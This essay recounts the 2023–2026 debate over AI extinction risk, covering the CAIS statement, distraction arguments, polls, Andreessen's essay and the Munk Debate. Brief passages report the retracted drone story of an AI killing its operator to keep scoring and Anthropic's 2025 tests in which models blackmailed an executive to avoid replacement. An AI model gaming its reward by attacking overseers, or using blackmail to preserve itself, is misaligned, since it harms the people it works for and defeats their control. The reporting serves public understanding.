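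Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, quoted both of them and wasn't convinced. In *AI #15* (2023), he backed the measures on Shavit's list but asked whether they amounted to most of what was needed or almost nothing. He reasoned that if audits would not prevent extinction, a coalition for audits was worth having mainly as groundwork for something that would. The disagreement about tactics therefore depended on how large the risk was.

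Mowshowitz still called the statement "a very good sentence", because it refuted a particular bad argument. On 2 June Lakshya Jain tweeted that he generally heard the extinction claim only from people with no experience of engineering AI. Alyssa Vance replied by pointing to the signatories, who included the leaders of the biggest laboratories and hundreds of academics. She was plainly right on that narrow point, despite Schneier's second thoughts. The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed with Mowshowitz and called the sentence a mistake from every point of view except perhaps the accelerationists'.

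### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The longest-lasting reply was that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes. Hendrycks had already answered this objection on Twitter on the day of the statement. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. Within a week CAIS had endorsed several proposals from the AI ethics community, including legal liability for developers, which would cover both copyright infringement and help with chemical weapons.

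Both sides mostly asserted their positions. Swoboda and colleagues later set the critics' case out as an argument with premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they argue for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer public debate towards future risks;
   - politicians aim their bills at possible future systems.
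2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

They found little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives were already powerful before the statement. Politicians did not neglect present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They also doubted the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, though they accepted that some distraction was possible.

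Their reply is weakest on the companies. They cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators, and infer that the company's strategy was to suppress talk of all harms. A company could easily do that and also prefer to talk in public about the distant future. Their reconstruction also makes the critics' case harder to defend than necessary, because it requires four effects when one large effect would be enough. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which ran the pause letter.

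For facts, the paper leans on evidence that Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, gathered in late 2023. He looked at what happened to the ethics camp after extinction reached the front pages:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four round tables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk.
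- **Search interest.** Google searches for the best-known ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or rose.
- **Followers.** Ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender had sudden jumps.
- **Funding.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to Gebru's institute, DAIR.

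This rules out a collapse, but not a smaller loss. Interest in all AI topics grew that year, so the ethics camp might have grown faster without the competition. Grunewald tried to allow for this with a statistical model that separated interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. Most of the effects he found were indistinguishable from zero. In the largest, more interest in extinction went with more interest in Emily Bender. The clearest sign of distraction was in copyright, which drew somewhat less interest when extinction drew more. He conceded that the model probably left out other causes. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the grants of August 2023 are weak evidence about a change of mood in May.

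An experiment avoids the problem of the missing comparison. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three studies from 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group saw five news items about AI, all on a single theme (catastrophe, present harms or benefits), and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

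Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. The only possible sign of distraction was in the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest study did not reproduce it.

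The paper's title is a little stronger than its findings. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went too far when it cited this study to declare that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Someone filling in a questionnaire can worry about two things at once, but a minister with one summit to host or an editor with one front page has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that the experiment counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and expertise. The critics' best evidence is a single case, the British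 summit.

### What the American public thought

On 2 and 3 June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed the CAIS extinction statement to 2,407 American adults recruited online, and weighted their answers to match the population. It estimated that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. When the question was about support instead of agreement, the estimates were 58 per cent in support and 22 per cent opposed. Rethink Priorities had asked about a pause in a separate poll in April.

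The other answers make the majority look less impressive. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 26 per cent, but a minority of very high answers raised it. The median was 15 per cent, and the most common answer was around 1 per cent. About two-thirds of Americans worried "only a little bit" or not at all about AI in their daily lives, almost the same share as in mid-April, before Hinton's resignation, the Senate hearing and the statement.

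People can also agree that something should be a global priority without giving anything up. Rethink Priorities warned that people who supported the statement might not support any particular policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, concluded that campaigns built on existential risk had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health.

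Some people who disagreed with the statement made a version of the distraction argument. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason, given by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, with many naming climate change.

### The call for a ban in October 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement. Unlike the 2023 statement, it called for a prohibition, in this case on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as they had in 2023. People far from the field also signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry.

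Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the later text. Hendrycks had expected roughly this in 2023, when he kept policy out of the extinction statement so as not to lose people. The three would agree that their product might kill everyone, but they would not endorse a ban on building it. The later text addresses Shapira's complaint, and it would be hard to sign by mistake, as Schneier did with the extinction statement. But it lacked the names that had made the 2023 statement front-page news.

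## June 2023: Andreessen's essay and the hardening split

On 30 May, the day of the extinction statement, the computer scientist Perry Metzger tweeted that opponents of what he called the AI "panic" needed to organise. They had a label and many jokes, but nobody with anything like Hinton's fame had made their case to the general public until Marc Andreessen did a week later.

In between, Twitter users spent a day arguing about a Vice report that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulated test. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He said the drone got points for destroying missile sites and killed the operator, who sometimes told it to hold fire, so that it could keep scoring. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.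 The story matched Hinton's argument about subgoals almost too well, since the drone attacked the operator only as a means to a higher score.

There had been no simulation. Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. *AI #15* records how Twitter users reacted before the correction. A few believed the whole story. Yudkowsky asked for confirmation, and Tyler Cowen called its quick spread a sign of "motivated belief". Many others decided that someone must have rigged the simulation to get this result, which sounded sceptical but still assumed there had been one. Mowshowitz, the newsletter's author, admitted that he too had underestimated the chance that Hamilton had made it all up.

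The failure Hamilton described isn't absurd. One critic correctly objected that a drone that needs permission to fire gains nothing by killing the person who gives it, but a drone that fires unless someone stops it would gain by killing the person who can stop it. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna keeps a list of real cases in which trained systems exploited badly chosen scoring rules. Still, Hamilton's story gave a new example to anyone who wanted to call the fear of AI a panic.

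### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen co-created the Mosaic web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z. On 6 June the firm published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which was almost 7,000 words long (Fortune, 2023). He argued that intelligence improves nearly everything people care about, from health to scientific discovery, and that AI would give everyone more of it. He predicted that every child would have an "infinitely patient" tutor, that every scientist would have a tireless collaborator, and that better advice for commanders would reduce deaths in war. He called developing AI a moral obligation.

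Andreessen explained the opposition with an idea economists apply to reform movements, "Baptists and Bootleggers". During Prohibition in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited because the ban removed their legal competitors. In the AI debate, he considered the Baptists to be people who truly fear disaster, and the bootleggers to be chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually win. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which politicians sold as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks grew larger after it passed.

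Altman had already faced this charge of regulatory capture in the Senate, but Andreessen made it with more contempt. He added that anyone who draws a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating the essay, followed a link in that passage to Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI as well as some dangers. Jacobs also pointed out that Andreessen never questioned his own motives, although he would grow richer if AI succeeded. By the essay's own reasoning, an investor in AI companies who campaigns against regulating them could also be a bootlegger.

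Andreessen conceded that exposing people's motives was not enough, and went through five risks. He treated the fear that AI will damage society as a dispute about censorship. He argued that any system for restricting even terrible speech attracts governments and activists who keep demanding more restrictions, as he had seen happen in social media. He also wrongly attributed the term "AI alignment" to people worried about such harms, when safety researchers had long used it for their own work. And he equated algorithmic bias with hate speech, which ignores harms such as a biased program refusing someone a loan.

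Andreessen gave the standard economists' reply to fears about jobs, which is that people who predict mass unemployment wrongly assume a fixed amount of work. He argued that automation lowers prices, customers spend their savings on other things, and new industries hire the displaced workers. History has supported him so far. The argument shows that demand will grow, but it doesn't establish that people will do the work to meet it. Andreessen considered a machine that could replace all human labour, and answered that the same cycle would repeat. But if AI is also cheaper at the new jobs, employers have little reason to hire people for them.

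On inequality, Andreessen argued that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone, as Tesla did when it moved from an expensive sports car to cheaper models. This explains why most people will get to use AI, but not how someone whose wages have fallen will share in the profits.

Andreessen accepted one of the five risks, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He wrote that laws already forbid hacking, theft and bioweapons, and that the police and armed forces can use AI for defence. That is sensible for fraud, where a court can punish the offender and compensate the victim. It is less reassuring for an engineered disease, because the attacker may not care about prison and defenders may need months to produce a vaccine.

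Andreessen ended the essay by calling for large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they can, with no government protection for either, and for open-source developers to face no regulatory barriers. He also wanted governments to work with companies on defensive uses. His main demand was that the West beat China, which he called the greatest risk.

### Can software want anything?

Andreessen argued that fear of the remaining risk, extinction, rests on a category error. In his view, animals and people fight because billions of years of evolution rewarded those that won, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" because it is not alive, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

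This is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to hate people or crave power by instinct, but Hinton's argument assumed neither. It assumed only a system that pursues some objective and is good at finding the steps towards it. A chess program is not alive and feels nothing about winning, but it still finds winning moves. Jacobs noticed that the essay relies on the same distinction between behaviour and feeling where that helps its argument, since the tutor that gives each child "the machine version of infinite love" is also just code. If a program can behave patiently without feeling patience, it can also pursue a goal without wanting anything.

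The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attacked the claim that people would stay in control. He pointed out that the engineers who built the Chernobyl power station did not want it to melt down, so good intentions guarantee little. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, proposed a prize for "compressing the largest number of questionable assumptions" into one sentence and named Andreessen's line about wanting as a likely winner.

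Andreessen defended himself in two long conversations. In one, on Twitter's live audio feature, Spaces, he talked with Anton Troynikov, founder of the AI database company Chroma, and took questions from a select audience of AI entrepreneurs that included Beff Jezos. Moment of Zen republished the discussion on 15 June as *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In the other, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, mostly agreed with him but asked harder questions.

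In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Thompson raised the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Andreessen replied that this machine would have to be clever enough to defeat every safeguard and also stupid enough to care only about paperclips. He added that chatbots could already reason well about morality. But knowing what people consider right is different from acting on it. The safety camp calls this orthogonality, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Thompson observed that Andreessen seemed to hold a version of it himself, since he expected machines to have superhuman intelligence and no will. Andreessen compared the safety camp's version to Marxist false consciousness but did not explain why his own was different.

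He also objected that the fear of extinction is not science. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asked, and how would anyone know that danger was getting close? The criticism was fair for much of the writing on the subject, which relied on thought experiments and offered few measurements. But the self-copying test that Altman had proposed to senators three weeks earlier would be one such measurement. In related experiments in 2025, Anthropic put models from several companies into invented office scenarios, and some of the models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Such contrived tests provide little evidence about the odds of extinction, but they do count against the claim that software cannot act as though it had goals of its own.

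Thompson asked for the testable hypothesis behind Andreessen's own position. Andreessen answered that existing systems were not seizing their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth. He said he would change his mind if an AI began building its own chip factories or hired someone to kill him. These are real tests, but an AI that can build chip factories may already be hard to stop, which is why Yudkowsky wanted to act before the evidence arrived.

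Andreessen told Stratechery that he favoured humility and progress one step at a time, which is hard to reconcile with his essay's section on pursuing AI with "maximum force and speed". Thompson also asked whether open-source models would help China. Andreessen said that Chinese espionage was so good that China probably got nightly updates from the American laboratories anyway. If so, publishing the models would give China little extra help, but the United States would also gain little from racing, because China would copy each advance the next day.

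### The dial of progress

Mowshowitz wrote detailed answers to Andreessen's essay and to Cowen's criticism of the extinction statement, then deleted them. He respected both men and thought their arguments were so poor that rebutting them missed the point. That month he published his explanation, which was that they were voting on technology as a whole. In this picture, society has a single dial that runs from needing permission for everything to being free to build houses, power stations and software without asking, and any public warning about AI, however narrow, turns it toward needing permission.

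People who hold this view have a serious case. They believe that rich countries have made it too hard to build almost anything, and that the harm is enormous but goes unnoticed because people don't miss medicines that were never invented. Their favourite example is nuclear power. Thompson argued in the interview that it is very safe compared with the pollution from other power plants, and that it could have solved global warming if excessive caution had not held it back. They also doubt that politicians can write a narrow rule against extinction. They think a broad law is more likely, and that it would protect large companies and restrict useful products without addressing the real danger. If so, the best course is to praise progress loudly in public and deal with any extreme risk quietly, among experts and officials.

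Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He said he would turn the dial of progress up nearly as far as it would go, even at some risk from AI, because a more prosperous and hopeful society would make better decisions. But he wanted people to stop using arguments they knew to be bad, and proposed that the two sides openly discuss which narrow measures might work.

One reader of the essay objected that the single dial was partly a story people told themselves to excuse their own shouting. During the pandemic, officials had assumed the public could not follow a message about scarce masks, so they gave cruder messages that turned out to be wrong. Another reader asked how the theory fitted Andreessen, who had opposed new apartment buildings in his own wealthy town.

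Another problem with Mowshowitz's theory is that it explained an argument by the motive behind it, which was also the main complaint about Andreessen's essay. The programmer Paul Crowley had called that habit "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why someone holds a view instead of showing that it is wrong. Thompson put a similar theory to Andreessen, asking whether he dismissed the risk because no sensible middle path was possible. Andreessen said he dismissed it because the doomers' case was neither engineering nor science. Someone deliberately trying to shift the debate might say the same, but the simpler reading is that he meant it.

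### Ng's conversations and the Munk Debate

Andrew Ng tried to find out what the other side believed, and asked people on Twitter whom he should consult. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but that he respected Hinton and Bengio and felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind. He thought Andreessen was right that new technologies set off moral panics, though he worried more about lost jobs. The evidence cited for this pattern of panics was Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old alarms about elevators, cars and recorded sound. Jacobs asked where the archive lists people who warned about a technology and were right.

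Ng talked to Bengio, and then to Hinton. Ng and Hinton held opposite views about the risk of extinction from AI, but Analytics India Magazine reported that they agreed that AI researchers needed a consensus on risk like the one climate scientists have on warming, and that AI models understand the world to some degree.

In October 2023 Ng said that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open source, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit Ng's claim. Musk replied that the danger lay in supercomputers costing billions of dollars, not in "some startup in a garage". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) covered the dispute, in which LeCun also attacked those warning of extinction.

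At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June, Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google). The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes won.

About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate, and support fell by a few percentage points. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won, although most of the audience still disagreed with them. A shift that small is weak evidence of who argued better. The motion also did not specify a probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could reasonably have voted either way.

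### Was the split real?

Twitter gave people reasons to exaggerate their differences. Andreessen told Stratechery that he treated it as a video game, following or blocking people based on a single tweet and unblocking anyone who asked. He followed 22,000 accounts and said he could not manage them otherwise. That is understandable, but it is a poor way to find opponents who argue patiently. The writer Mike Solana claimed that apart from a handful of Bay Area rationalists, nobody who warned of extinction meant it. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, tweeted that most people worried about extinction and most people worried about bias were sincere. Some readers took even this as a demand never to accuse anyone of bad faith.

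A survey conducted outside Twitter suggests that experts did disagree, but less neatly than the split on the platform implied. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. They tended either to see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, or to see advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own.

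That is close to the dispute between Andreessen and Hinton. Thirty-seven per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, while 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge. But the respondents did not split into two opposing groups. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so a fair number must have agreed with both. Only 17 per cent thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time.

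Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21 per cent of respondents said they knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence, the term for Hinton's point that more control helps with almost any goal. Among those familiar with research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

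People may instead read about the subject because they are already worried. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey, and in a sample this small they could account for part of the pattern. Field also gave participants short passages to read, some arguing that AI is dangerous, and their views barely changed. Reading one passage is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that better information would quickly close the gap.

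### The accelerationists after June 2023

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published a second essay, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) counted 5,221 words and said he went too far near the end, where he listed enemies. These included "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", so the list covered both camps that had spent the spring attacking each other. He also wrote that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI were a form of murder, and he named Beff Jezos among the movement's patron saints. James Pethokoukis, who interviewed him for *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, found nothing in the manifesto to disagree with.

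That December, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now ran a computer hardware start-up. In 2024 Metzger and Verdon helped to set up Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group in Washington of the kind Metzger had asked for. By then Andreessen's firm had much more money to spend on the cause than any group of Twitter users. In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump, partly over AI policy.

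In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that started with more than $100 million. It opposed state regulation of AI, and an early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Andreessen had warned in 2023 that the heads of big AI companies would use regulation to form a cartel, but his firm was now funding a campaign against regulation alongside a leader of one of those companies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

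By June 2026 Andreessen was advising the president as a member of his council on science and technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. In the summary on his firm's site, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026) argue that the main barriers to progress are regulation, policy choices and infrastructure rather than the technology. Andreessen had said much the same in 2023, before he became a presidential adviser.

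In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo, which they thought was missing from the debate. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take time to adapt. They want institutions reformed now, and they consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their position depends on adaptation remaining slower even if AI automates AI research. They take that possibility seriously without assuming that it would lead to superintelligence.
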